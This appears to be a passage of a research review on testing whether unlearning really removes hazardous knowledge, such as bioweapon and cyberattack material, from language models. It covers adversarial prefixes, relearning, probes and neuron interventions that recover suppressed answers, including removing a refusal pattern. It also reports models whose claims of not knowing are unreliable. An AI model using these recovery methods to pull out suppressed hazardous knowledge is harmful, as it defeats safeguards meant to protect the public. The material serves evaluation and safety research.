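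Another weakness of the choose task is that the added text could supply the answer. The text was up to five tokens long, and each token, drawn from a vocabulary of nearly 32,000, can carry about log₂ 32,000 ≈ 15 bits, so the whole text could carry up to about 75. Specifying one of four letters takes only 2 bits. Because the search ran separately for each question, it could have found text that pushes the model towards the correct letter even if the model knows nothing about the subject. This may be why the base and unlearned models scored so similarly.

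Even within the generate task, the result for NPO depends on the measure. Besides counting successes, Feng and colleagues calculated the *adversarial compression ratio*, the length of the answer divided by the length of the shortest text that produces it. A lower ratio means the answer is harder to extract. The median in biology was 2.50 for the base model, 1.58 after NPO and 1.25 after RMU. By this measure, NPO made a typical answer harder to extract, although the number of successes rose. RMU did better than NPO on both measures.

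### One answer or the best of many

Testers usually use *greedy decoding*, in which the model picks the most probable token at each step. Deployed chatbots often choose among probable tokens at random, so users may see answers that greedy decoding would miss. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) therefore draw k answers to each question and record the expected score of the most revealing one. On three common test sets, this score rose sharply with k for almost all the unlearning methods they tried.

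One of their examples also shows how this procedure can mislead. The question is which bus number would replace route 666 to Hel in Poland, and the news article the model was meant to forget gives 669. A model unlearned with NPO wrote something irrelevant under greedy decoding but produced 669 in at least one of 64 random samples. So did a model retrained without the article, presumably by guessing a number close to 666. A model with a 2% chance of guessing an answer will produce it at least once in 64 attempts about 73% of the time (1 − 0.98⁶⁴). Drawing many samples can reveal suppressed knowledge, but it also makes a lucky guess more likely, so the score needs to be compared with that of a model that never learned the fact.

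### When further training supplies the answer

Researchers who use a relearning test assume that whatever the model regains was there all along. That assumption fails if the training examples help with the test questions, a form of *information injection*. Feng and colleagues looked for this effect in TOFU, a test set about 200 invented authors. They wrote ten multiple-choice questions on each author and used the small model Phi-1.5, which came out before TOFU. They trained it on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions and tested it on questions about other authors.

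Knowing one invented author's birthplace should not help with another's, but accuracy on the held-out questions rose significantly. The model can't have been recovering forgotten facts, because it had never seen them. The questions must have shared cues, such as a type of option that tends to be right. Practice with the format may have helped the model use these cues, but a model that had learned only the format would still have to guess. The cues could be in TOFU itself, which would affect other studies that use it, or only in the team's multiple-choice versions.

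WMDP may have similar cues. Sondej and Yang looked at cybersecurity questions on which an unlearned model's accuracy rose after it trained on different facts from the same field. The correct answer was the longest of the four options in 11 of these 21 questions (52%), compared with one of the seven other questions they examined (14%). A gap at least this large in the same direction would arise by chance about one time in eleven. Still, always choosing the longest option would have got about twice as many of the 21 questions right as guessing. The wording also gave some answers away. One question asks what a setting called "max_len" does, and the correct answer is that it sets the maximum length of an input.

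A tester can reduce this problem by choosing training material that does not reveal the tested facts. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) trained unlearned models on some of the target facts and tested them on others that nobody could guess from the first group. For facts that the models had learned in their original training, this recovered 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning. This training could not have taught the models the tested facts directly, but shared cues in the wording of the questions could explain part of the recovery.

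Training on an unrelated subject gives clearer evidence. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, trained six unlearned versions of Llama-3 8B Instruct on school mathematics problems. The RMU version's score on WMDP biology rose from 28.1% to 69.5%, close to the original model's 73.2%, while its general knowledge score fell by three points. The maths problems could not have taught it virology, so most of what it regained must have survived the unlearning.

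The result for a model unlearned with gradient difference is less clear. Its biology score rose from 26.4% to 54.1%, but its general knowledge score rose about as much, from 24.9% to 54.7%. The training had repaired a badly damaged model, which raised both scores.

These are letter scores. The author also read some of the models' written answers after a different intervention, which removed one pattern from their internal activity. On questions that two RMU-based models got right by the letter rule only after this intervention, the written reasoning supported the correct answer in only 40% and 47% of the samples, compared with 63% and 60% on questions they had answered correctly all along. The samples were small, but they suggest that a recovered letter score overstates how much usable knowledge has come back, partly because these models reason poorly about biology anyway.

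A reference model can help distinguish injecting knowledge from recovering it. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) uses one for each of 45 combinations of model and random seed. If a relearning procedure raises the reference model's score as much as the unlearned model's, the procedure has supplied the answers. If only the unlearned model improves, it had probably kept the answers.

### How much can a prefix carry?

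Prefixes raise the same concern, even though they leave the model's weights alone. In earlier work that Feng and colleagues discuss, a prefix of 100 tokens raised an unlearned model's accuracy on WMDP biology to nearly 55%. They ask whether the prefix could have contained the answers. Naming one of four options takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so answers to 55% of about 1,300 questions would need

1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits.

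A prefix of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of nearly 32,000 can carry up to

100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits.

The prefix therefore has just enough room. The requirement is actually lower, because guessing alone gets a quarter of the questions right. If the prefix supplied 40% of the answers and the model guessed the rest, the model would score 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 55%, and the prefix would need only 1,040 bits.

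The prefix had room for the answers, but it probably didn't contain them. The researchers had fitted it on fewer than ten questions, whose correct letters amount to at most 18 bits. The fitting also drew on the base model, which can answer many of the test questions, but only through its behaviour on those same few. It is hard to see how the letters for almost 1,300 other questions could have got into the prefix. A prefix that favoured one letter would score about 25%, and one that encouraged the model to choose long, detailed options might gain a few points from cues of the kind that Sondej and Yang describe. More likely, most of the rise came from the prefix restoring access to knowledge that the model still had.

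In a separate experiment to support their suspicion, Feng and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the biology test until it overfitted. They fitted a prefix to this model using seven of the questions, then gave the prefix to the original model. The original model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%, which is about 177 more correct answers.

Here the team had trained on all the test answers before fitting the prefix, so the answers did have a source. The result shows at most that a prefix can carry test answers from one model to another, not that this happened in the earlier work, where nobody had trained a model on the test. Even the claim that a prefix can do this isn't fully established, because a good prefix may also help a small model use what it already knows. Fitting a second prefix to the original model, without the extra training, would show how much of the 14-point gain comes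 from the small model's existing knowledge.

### Outputs that are not answers

The letter and text rules always produce an answer, because they only compare four candidates. A tester who reads what the model writes has to decide what to do when it writes something else. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, checked whether the next token after each WMDP biology question was A, B, C or D. For Zephyr-7B after RMU, it was one of these letters only 36.9% of the time, which they round to 40%. The model's accuracy depends heavily on how a tester treats the other 63.1%:

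| Treatment of outputs that are not letters | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 14.3% |
| Count a quarter of them as right, as if the model had guessed | 30.1% |
| Use whichever of the four letters is most probable | 30.2% |
| Leave them out | 38.7% |

The base model scored 66.5%. A score of 14.3% is below the guessing level mainly because the model often fails to give a letter, so it doesn't show that the forgetting was very thorough.

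The 38.7% covers only the questions that received a valid letter, and those are not a random sample. RMU disrupts a model most when the text resembles the forget set, so the model may have answered normally where the question was furthest from that material. Those could also be the questions whose answers RMU had affected least. The 38.7% may therefore overstate how much knowledge the model still has but fails to show because it doesn't answer in the right form. Jang and colleagues say the figure supports the idea that unlearning may suppress knowledge mainly at the output.

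On a test of 1,273 questions, a valid-answer rate of 36.9% means about 470 valid answers, and 182 of those were right. A model would get that result if it knew 86 answers and guessed the other 384. Those 86 are 18% of the questions with valid answers but only 7% of the whole test. Applying the 18% to all the questions would wrongly imply that the model knows about 230 answers instead of 86.

Jang and colleagues' own data are evidence against doing so. When the model's output was not a letter, the most probable of the four letters was right 25.2% of the time, about what guessing would give. The letters therefore show no sign of hidden knowledge on those questions, and the paper later concludes that answer format generally does not hide knowledge in unlearned models. This goes a little too far in the other direction, because picking the most probable letter may be uninformative where unlearning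 has disrupted the model's use of letters. It would also help to know the base model's accuracy on the same 470 questions, since 38.7% means much more forgetting if the base model got 90% right than if it got 50%.

A model can still give mostly valid answers after unlearning. ELM, which trains a model to write like a novice in the dangerous subject, reached a similar overall accuracy of about 30%, but around 90% of its answers were valid letters. An overall score of 30% can therefore come from a model that usually answers and is usually wrong, or from one that mostly fails to answer.

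An "I don't know" option gives a model a valid way to decline, but the model may choose it only because of its position in the list. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, added it as a fifth option, E, and found that models unlearned with gradient ascent and its variants, including NPO, chose it often. These models were favouring the last position rather than reporting ignorance, since they chose E about as often when it read "I like the weather in California". When the team shuffled the positions, the NPO model chose "I don't know" 19.2% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 17.7%, both close to the 20% expected from picking at random.

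Refusals in conversation are also easy to misread. Gu and colleagues further trained an RMU model to say it didn't know, and it declined 63% of the biology questions. When they asked again, it declined only 26% of the questions both times. A tester who counted the initial refusals as forgetting would overstate how stable the refusals were. An answer on the second attempt doesn't prove that the model retained the knowledge, because the answer may be made up.

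Written answers have the same problem as multiple-choice letters, because a model scores zero whether it writes gibberish or doesn't know the answer. Fan and colleagues measured the share of written answers that imply the correct one, which fell from 0.70 in the base model to 0.16 after RMU and 0.02 after NPO. The NPO model tends to write nonsense, so its lower score doesn't necessarily mean it knows less. *RA²* (2026) makes such failures visible by reporting, alongside the usual scores, the share of outputs that are empty, extremely short or highly repetitive. Gradient ascent and gradient difference produced these outputs throughout its tests.

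### An injection budget and a leakage matrix

Feng and colleagues propose that a test should add as little information to the model as possible and should cover the ways people will use the model. To apply the first principle, they recommend that researchers measure how much information a test could inject and set a fixed *injection budget* in advance.

Counting bits is the easiest way to measure injection, but it can mislead, because a long set of maths problems contains far more bits than a 100-token prefix but no biology. Feng and colleagues also measure injection by how much training on one set of facts improves scores on unrelated facts, as in their experiment with the invented authors. This is closer to what a tester needs to know, because it measures the information that helps with the test.

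They also recommend memorisation tests, such as the compression ratio, as a strict standard. If a short text makes the model produce a much longer passage that it had supposedly forgotten, the passage was probably still in the model, because the text was too short to contain much of it. Failing to find such a text doesn't show that the passage is gone. This argument doesn't work for single-letter answers, because even five added tokens are longer than the answer.

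To apply the second principle, they recommend a *cross-format leakage matrix*, which reports how much of the target still comes out in each format. It contains success rates instead of the correlations in Campbell and Fiske's matrix, so a developer can fill it in for a single unlearned model. Their results for the choose, option and generate tasks are an example. They also tested chemistry, which none of their models had unlearned. On the choose and option tasks, the RMU model did about as well in chemistry as the base model, while the NPO models did worse. Without the chemistry results, a reader could have attributed all of NPO's losses in biology to forgetting.

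## Is knowledge that no question brings out still inside the network?

Every column in a leakage matrix depends on what a model writes or on the probabilities it gives to possible outputs. A tester can add columns that don't, by reading the numbers inside the network, changing them, or training the model further. "Still inside" means something different in each case. If a classifier can read a fact from the internal numbers, the fact is *decodable*, though the model may not use it. If changing the numbers changes the answer, the model *uses* them. If a little further training restores answers that the training could not have supplied, the weights still held them. Each method is prone to different errors, so the tester needs the same measurements for the base model and for retained subjects, as in the rest of the matrix.

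### How a linear probe works

As a model processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called the *hidden state* (4,096 numbers in Llama 3 8B). A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read one thing from that list. *LUMOS* (2026), a paper on tracing knowledge from training data to answers, gives a typical procedure:

1. Write each question twice, once followed by a correct answer and once by a wrong one, preferably a mistake that the model itself has made.
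2. Run both versions through the model and record the hidden state h of the last token at every layer.
3. For each layer, fit weights w and a constant b so that p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)) is close to 1 after correct answers and close to 0 after wrong ones.
4. On a second set of questions, find the layer whose probe best separates the two.
5. Report the average p for the correct answers to a third set.

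A probe that has found nothing should average about 0.5. But the reported figure covers only correct answers, so a probe that tended to rate every answer as correct would also score well. Readers need the average for wrong answers too. The procedure also gives the model the answer, so it tests something closer to recognition than to recall.

The language model's weights stay fixed, but the probe is trained. A linear classifier with 4,096 inputs can perfectly separate up to 4,097 examples with any labels, unless the examples line up in some special way. WMDP's 1,273 biology questions yield 2,546 examples, so a probe could fit them perfectly even if the labels were random. Therefore, only its accuracy on new questions can be evidence that the knowledge is in the network.

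Even on new questions, a probe may succeed through a shortcut. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read a word's part of speech. Such a probe could simply memorise that "walk" is usually a verb, without reading anything about the word's role in the sentence. Their remedy is a *control task*. The tester gives every distinct word a random part of speech, relabels the text accordingly and trains the same kind of probe on it. The language model can't have learned these random labels, so any success should come from the probe. The difference between the two scores is the probe's *selectivity*:

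selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

Control tasks have their own difficulties. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored about 94% on parts of speech and 74% on the control task. Judged by selectivity, the gap between those scores, it was the worst probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. A hidden state normally identifies the word it came from, which is enough for a probe to look up that word's random label. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) raises the related objection that the ideal solver of a control task is a pure memoriser, so the task can be much easier than a real language task.

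A control task for unlearning is useful if it contains the shortcut the tester is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives an example. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will help the model when it answers directly. States from early in the reasoning help more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. Correct options in the WMDP test may tend to be longer, so someone probing for its answers could likewise shuffle the labels among answers of equal length.

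### When the probe learns the target itself

A probe fitted on the forget set may learn part of the target from that data, which is another case of information injection. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) shows how large this effect can be in a network that sorts pictures into ten classes. The team used four unlearning methods to make the network forget one class. They then froze everything except a new final layer, which served as the probe, and trained it on all ten classes. The network's own accuracy on the forgotten class had fallen to about 0%, but the probe recognised that class 70% to 83% of the time, compared with 98.2% for the original network.

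A network retrained from scratch without the forgotten class scored 45.1%, far above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. Features learned from the other nine classes were evidently enough for the probe to recognize much of the tenth. The four unlearned networks kept between 47% and 72% of the original network's advantage over this 45.1% baseline. These shares are still substantial, but they would be much higher if the baseline were zero.

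The alternative is to fit the probe on retained material and test it on the target. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) does this with texts generated by an artificial grammar. The probe is trained to read a hidden symbol from texts that use only the rules the model should keep, then tested on reading the same symbol where the text uses a deleted rule. Its training texts contain no deleted rules, so it can't learn them. Its accuracy is high only if the model still represents the deleted rules, and does so in the same way as the others. A low score may therefore mean that the information has changed form.

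*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) uses a similar precaution with passages that models had memorised. In every model tested, a probe fitted on several memorised passages could detect another outside that set. It still could after five published unlearning methods, and after the model was trained to imitate one that had never memorised the text. But the probe detects only that the model has memorised something, which is weaker than recovering the words. The pattern it detects is also separable from the mechanism that recites the passage, so the model may not use that pattern when it recites.

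In the same paper, the probe's accuracy fell below chance after a treatment aimed at this pattern, even though the two kinds of passage remained separable. If a probe sorts passages into two equal groups and is right only 10% of the time, reversing its answers gives 90% accuracy. An auditor who looked only at the 10% would wrongly conclude that the knowledge had been deleted.

### Reading out whole answers

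Li and colleagues checked their RMU models with linear probes and found little remaining knowledge. *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, the 2026 paper on hidden representations (the Mount Fuji example comes from another paper with the same main title), argues that such probes are too weak. The argument starts from the last step of a language model, which turns the final hidden state R into a score for every token, V = WR + b, and then turns the scores into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as 7, 6 and 5. If moving the hidden state in some direction v raises all the scores equally, whatever the model encodes along v does not affect its next token.

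The paper's theorem states this in terms of mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Let S be the sensitive content and Z the output token. The mutual information between S and Z is at most ε² times the variance of the signal along v, where ε measures how unequally a move along v changes the scores. The mutual information between S and the hidden state R has a lower bound that does not depend on ε. Training could therefore reduce the leak at the output to zero while leaving the hidden state as informative as before, but only experiments can show whether this happens in practice.

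The team built a probe for each layer, a new final step initialized from the model's own. They trained it on some of the forget-set answers and tested whether it could produce others. One question was which year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. Models unlearned with NPO, SimNPO and a method called SAM answered 2004, 2000 and 2001, but the probes at a layer shortly before the output gave the right year, 2005, for all three. The team found substantial leakage of this kind on three test sets, including in models unlearned with RMU, which had looked robust to linear probes.

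Such a probe is also much harder to trust, because it could learn the answers itself during training. For a model of this size, a new final step has about 131 million adjustable numbers (32,000 tokens × 4,096), compared with 4,097 for a linear probe. Testing it on held-out answers removes most of this worry, but two questions may concern the same news article, so training on one answer can sometimes help the probe with another. Running the same probe on a reference model that never read the articles would show how many answers the probe could write without them.

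### What unlearning changed in individual neurons

Probes show what can be read from a model. To find out what the model uses, researchers have to alter its internal activity and see whether its answers change. Shone and Dunlap (2026) did this at Anthropic in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, using public models that had undergone unlearning on the cybersecurity part of WMDP. They looked at single *neurons*, units that each add a fixed list of numbers, scaled up or down, to the running total that passes through the layers. Because the list is fixed, researchers can work out which words a neuron makes more likely. Their companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), describes a neuron that adds "John" to answers about two unrelated subjects, the authorship of the fourth Gospel and the password cracker John the Ripper.

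Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. The figures come from a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), which describes 23 unlearned models and 1,987 questions. When the researchers scored the answer letters, some models' accuracy was close to 25%. When they scored the answer texts, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

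"Most" is well above the 25% expected from guessing, but that baseline is too low here. The questions that the base model answered correctly will include some whose wording reveals the answer, and a model never trained on cybersecurity would also do well on those. The other nine models may have lost the facts, or their training may have made the facts undetectable by this scoring rule too.

The study found two main mechanisms. In one, cybersecurity text sets off a disturbance that scrambles the model's later calculations. Shone and Dunlap liken it to a backdoor, a trained behaviour that a particular kind of input switches on. According to 凤凰网, the methods that looked most successful when scored by answer letter use this mechanism.

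In the other mechanism, the model works out the answer and then suppresses it. The right answer seems to emerge about halfway through the layers and to be displaced near the output. The report lists gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR, a method designed to resist further training, under this mechanism. These methods increased the activity of a group of neurons that respond to all kinds of text, by 3 to 50 times in most cases and by several hundred times in TAR. Because these neurons aren't specific to one subject, the increase may partly explain why gradient ascent and NPO so often damage a model's writing on other subjects.

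To test these accounts, the researchers undid small parts of the change. In several models, restoring a few dozen of the roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some of the suppressed answers rank first again. The restored values come from a model that knows the answers, so they might have brought some knowledge back, but a separate experiment in the same report makes this unlikely. For 15 of 18 ordinary facts, erasing a single fact required changing between 44 and 273 neurons. If facts are spread that widely, a few dozen neurons could hardly contain many of them, but they could easily contain a mechanism that suppresses them all.

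Another intervention avoids the problem because it only removes activity from the model. Cybersecurity questions pushed the unlearned models' internal activity in a common direction. For two methods, CUT (the early form of RMU) and K-FADE, the researchers removed only the part of the activity that lay along this direction. The share of questions on which the right answer ranked first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%. Removing the same component every time can't supply the right answers to hundreds of different four-choice questions, so the models must already have had that information and used it once the disturbance was gone.

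Xiang and colleagues took a different precaution in their multilingual study of invented authors. They made a second model forget authors from the retain set, measured how this shifted its hidden states, and used the shift to counteract the original unlearning. This recovered facts about the originally forgotten authors, even though the correction was based on different ones. The team tuned the correction's strength to recover as much as possible, so their results describe the worst case and may include some lucky answers.

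Trained refusal seems to explain little of this. *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* looked for an internal refusal pattern in six models that had unlearned WMDP's biology material and found a clean one only in the model unlearned with a variant of RMU. Removing that pattern cut the model's refusal rate from 98% to 0%.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Further training can reveal knowledge that is in the weights but never reaches the hidden states. Deeb and Roger, whose 88% recovery figure has already come up, start from a strict definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Imagine that a model learns one date or the other, and then unlearns it. If removal is complete, nobody can tell from the final weights which date the model had learned:

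I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where Y is the answer, θ the weights after training, U the unlearning process and I mutual information. Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger try to recover the facts, and treat whatever comes back as evidence that the unlearning had only hidden it:

1. They collect facts that nobody could infer from one another, such as the year Juan Carlos I became king of Spain and the year Pac-Man came out.
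2. They make the model unlearn all of them, using plain statements.
3. They divide the facts into five groups of 157 and retrain the model on four groups as multiple-choice questions.
4. They test it on the fifth.

If unlearning has taught the model a general habit of withholding such facts, retraining it on four groups of them may break the habit for the fifth. The retraining can't teach the fifth group's answers, because the other four don't imply them. Ordinary relearning tests don't rule out that the retraining taught the answers, and they also have no clear standard for how fast a model without the knowledge would learn.

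Deeb and Roger checked the design with random birth years for invented people. A model that had never learned any of these birth years scored at most 31.2% on the fifth group after training on the other four. This is slightly above the 25% expected from guessing, but they took the best result over six learning rates and six rounds of training, which would raise a guesser's score too. The check covers only the birth years. For WMDP, they removed near-duplicates and questions that tested a skill, which left 785 of 3,260 questions, but these could still share cues in their wording.

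Their *recovery rate* is the unlearned model's accuracy on the fifth group after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. Dividing by the retrained original's accuracy cancels out any general benefit from practice with the format. For facts from the original training, the rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods they tried: RMU, gradient difference and training on wrong answers. These results come from models that had lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on retained material.

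The recovery rate includes correct guesses, so even a model that knows nothing would have a rate above zero. If the original model scores 80%, guessing alone would give a rate of 31%. A rate of 88% would mean a score of 70.4%, so the unlearned model would have recovered 83% of the original's advantage over guessing. This correction hardly affects the conclusion for these facts, but it matters for the birth years, which the models had learned in a short extra round of training. There the rate stayed high for RMU but fell below 35% for the other two methods, close to what guessing alone would produce. Those two methods may have removed the birth years, or hidden them in a way that the retraining could not undo.

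Deeb and Roger also tried the test in a case where they knew the knowledge was still present. They taught a model birth years by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it forget some of them by changing only the second half. Accuracy was 35% on the forgotten birth years and 82% on the retained ones. Retraining quickly raised accuracy on the forgotten ones to 83%, about the same as on the retained ones, so the test recovered roughly all of the knowledge that was still there.

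*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) objects to tests that change a model's weights, arguing that they produce a new model and so reveal little about the old one. Its own test changes only the prompt, by emphasising certain key words, and recovered about twice as much knowledge as randomly sampling the model's answers. The objection is fair if the question is what a user can get from the model as it stands. It is weaker if the question is whether the weights still contain the facts, because any fact the new model gives must have come from either the added training or the old weights.

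Retraining on unrelated material supports the same interpretation. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) found that such retraining almost completely restored the scores of models unlearned with RMU and with another method, LLMU. The mathematics exercises in the later forum post had the same effect for RMU. Deeb and Roger note, however, that the held-out-facts design doesn't suit skills such as programming, because training on some of the tasks would teach the model to do the others.

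### When the test finds nothing

RMU shows why a failed probe is weak evidence that a model has lost knowledge. Linear probes recover little knowledge from RMU models, but carefully written prompts, probes that write whole answers and further training have all brought it back. A probe reads the hidden states that a given text produces. If the text triggers a disturbance, those states may contain almost nothing useful even though the weights that store the facts are intact.

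A failed attempt at retraining is stronger evidence that the knowledge is gone, but how strong depends on how many training settings the tester tried. Deeb and Roger retrained a model protected by RepNoise, which adds noise to the internal representations of harmful text to resist such training. They reached the same accuracy as with the original model, but only after an extensive search over learning rates and training lengths. A tester who had tried one or two settings might have reported that the knowledge was gone. Deeb and Roger also point out that retraining could miss facts that a method had hidden separately in different parts of the network, because recovering one fact would not help recover the rest.

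Later methods try to close these gaps. Before each update, Sondej and Yang remove from the calculation the internal patterns that the target shares with ordinary text, so that unlearning acts only on what is specific to the target. They report that this withstands attempts to recover the knowledge and does little harm elsewhere. But *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes current unlearning methods as failing after just a few steps of further training.

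*Do LLMs Really Forget?* proposes a method called PARS, which trains the model against probes at several layers while the probes keep learning to extract the answers. On TOFU's invented authors, PARS eliminated leakage in ordinary answers and reduced leakage across 64 sampled answers by 82.7%. But the models had learned about these authors in a short extra round of training, and Deeb and Roger found that knowledge learned this way is easier to remove. Because PARS trains against probes, relearning is also a more independent test of it. After 75 steps of further training on a small part of a news collection the models had been trained to forget, the PARS model reproduced 61% less of the text word for word than a model unlearned with SAM, a method designed to resist relearning. On questions about the articles' content, the improvement was only 19%.

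## Was only the target lost, or did the model get worse more widely?

A model that has stopped producing sensible text will fail questions about the target in every format, and this perfect agreement will look like strong convergent evidence that the target was lost. Campbell and Fiske's discriminant criteria guard against this mistake, and ORT's retain-set figures showed how much of an apparent loss can be general decline. But how well a retain set detects general decline depends on the questions in it.

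Zeng, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Benign Memory Forgetting for Selective Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning*, describe an extreme case. They took models that read both text and pictures, trained them on 1,000 invented people, each with a profile and a computer-generated face, and then made them forget some of those people. One method, KL minimisation, raises the loss on the forget set and is meant to keep the model's outputs on the retain set unchanged. The resulting model replied "The is is is is" both when asked which city a person lived in and when asked for the hair colour of a person in a picture.

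The table gives scores out of 10 for LLaVA-OneVision after an attempt to make it forget 10% of the people. A separate language model did the scoring. The first two columns average the scores on questions that used a picture and questions that used a name.

| | Facts to forget | Facts to keep | Details visible in the picture | Meaningful text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning the profiles | 1.2 | 1.2 | 7.8 | 8.0 |
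| After learning the profiles | 8.4 | 8.3 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| KL minimisation | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| Refusal tuning | 5.5 | 7.1 | 4.5 | 7.8 |
| SMFA | 5.9 | 7.6 | 6.6 | 8.0 |

Judged on the first column alone, KL minimisation is clearly the best method. In *删了聊天记录，大模型就真的忘了吗？*, a Chinese news report from November, 王 (2026) quotes the team's leader, Zenglin Shi, as saying that a model that can barely express itself may get an excellent forgetting score if testers count only how little private information comes out.

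SMFA, the team's own method, trains the model to refuse and then undoes the weight changes that conflict most with what the model should keep. It is the most selective method here, but it closed only about 35% of the gap between the model that knew the profiles and the one that had never seen them.

The scores in the last column can reveal gibberish but not blanket refusal, because the scoring instructions assign a clear refusal 9 or 10. In one example, when asked about hair colour, a model made with another method, TIES-Merging, replied that it wasn't sure it could help. When 5% of the people had to be forgotten, that method scored 7.91 for meaningful text on a second base model, Qwen2.5-VL, slightly more than the 7.87 before unlearning, but its score for visible details was 0.03.

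### Choosing what else to test

To check that a model has kept its other knowledge, testers often use questions from a broad test such as MMLU, most of which is far from the target. *BLUR* (2025) argues that this distance makes unlearning methods look better than they are. The invented virology grid had rows for general biology and history. If the target is only the knowledge that would help someone make a virus more dangerous, a closer row could cover harmless virology, such as why flu vaccines change each year.

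Each row needs to use the same question formats as the target. If a tester used free-answer questions for virology and multiple choice for history, a model that had lost only the ability to write free answers would seem to have forgotten only virology. The base model should also do about equally well on each row.

Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, automate the choice of subjects. They extracted 584 topics from WMDP's biology questions, ranked related Wikipedia articles by similarity to each topic, and had a language model write five multiple-choice questions per article. The result is a curve instead of a single retained score:

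R(x) = average of [U(θ, c′) − U(θ′, c′)] over topics c′ at distance x from the target.

Here U is accuracy, θ is the base model and θ′ is the unlearned model. All eight methods tested on Llama 3 8B did the most damage close to the target. With ELM, accuracy recovered smoothly as distance from the target grew, while gradient difference and TAR caused steep losses at every distance. Earlier work had tested the same models on MMLU and reported little harm.

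Accuracy fell much less on the closest Wikipedia questions than on WMDP itself. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that the methods suppress particular phrasings more than the underlying concepts. This fits the results from changing the question format. However, the two sets of questions also have different authors and may differ in difficulty, which could explain part of the gap.

A topic's similarity to the target is also a poor guide to whether losing it is harmful. The article closest to "2001 anthrax attacks" is "Anthrax weaponization", which the developer might have wanted the model to forget. The article closest to "Agent Orange" is about an album of that name. Someone has to sort the nearby topics by hand, or at least check them, before counting a drop in performance on them as damage.

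Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, give useful rules for individual comparison questions: each should be well formed, the base model should answer it well, and the forget set should not contain the answer. They wrote one group of questions from keywords in the forget set, so a text about mixing explosives might lead to a question about mixing ingredients in cooking. On 75.2% of these questions, the unlearned models' replies earned the lowest possible score, usually because they were gibberish or fragments.

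For a second group of questions, on more distant subjects, the figure was 98.7%. Ko and colleagues trained a question-writing model to find failures and kept the questions that drew the worst replies, so a figure close to 100% was almost guaranteed and does not mean that the models had lost nearly all their other knowledge. Such a search is good for finding damage, but to estimate how common the damage is, a tester has to choose the questions without looking at the unlearned model's answers, as Ko and colleagues did for the first group.

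Comparison questions can also share the target's form instead of its subject. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) takes patterns from forget-set answers, such as step-by-step instructions, and applies them to harmless topics. A model that refuses those tasks has learned to avoid a form of answer. Questions about ordinary facts on nearby subjects might not reveal this.

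### Mastery of separate concepts

The target also needs to be divided into parts, because an average score can hide one that survived. *Beyond Single-Value Metrics* (Lang, Guo and colleagues, February 2025) introduced UNCD, which borrows a method that schools use to work out which parts of a subject a pupil has mastered. UNCD applies it to language models, including checkpoints saved during unlearning, and divides cyberattack into areas such as reconnaissance, initial access and privilege escalation.

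A table called the Q-matrix records which concepts each question tests. The diagnostic model then predicts the probability that pupil s answers question e correctly:

P(correct) = σ( f( (θ_s − β_e) ⊙ Q_e ) ).

θ_s lists the pupil's mastery of each concept, and β_e lists how difficult the question is on each one. Q_e contains a 1 for every concept the question tests and a 0 for the rest, so multiplying by it (⊙) leaves only the relevant concepts. The function f can only rise as mastery rises, and σ turns the result into a probability. Lang and colleagues fit all the unknown values to the record of right and wrong answers, then read off θ_s as the profile of what each model knows.

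Two versions of Llama 3 8B had similar overall accuracy but different profiles. Both were held close to the original model on the retain set during unlearning. The version unlearned with gradient ascent scored 56% and had lost mainly "resource development", while the version unlearned with NPO scored 57% and had declined in several areas. Another model scored only 17% overall but still showed some mastery of "collection", the gathering of data from a victim's systems.

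That last finding calls for caution because the mastery values are estimates on the diagnostic model's own scale, and 17% is below the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on the collection questions would have to be clearly above 25% to show that knowledge of collection survived. About 26,000 of the 34,000 cyberattack questions test a single technique, so a plain table of accuracy by area would give much of the same information. The diagnostic model is most useful for the other 8,000 questions, which test about two techniques each. Its estimates averaged over all areas correlate with accuracy at 0.93 or more, so the average adds little information.

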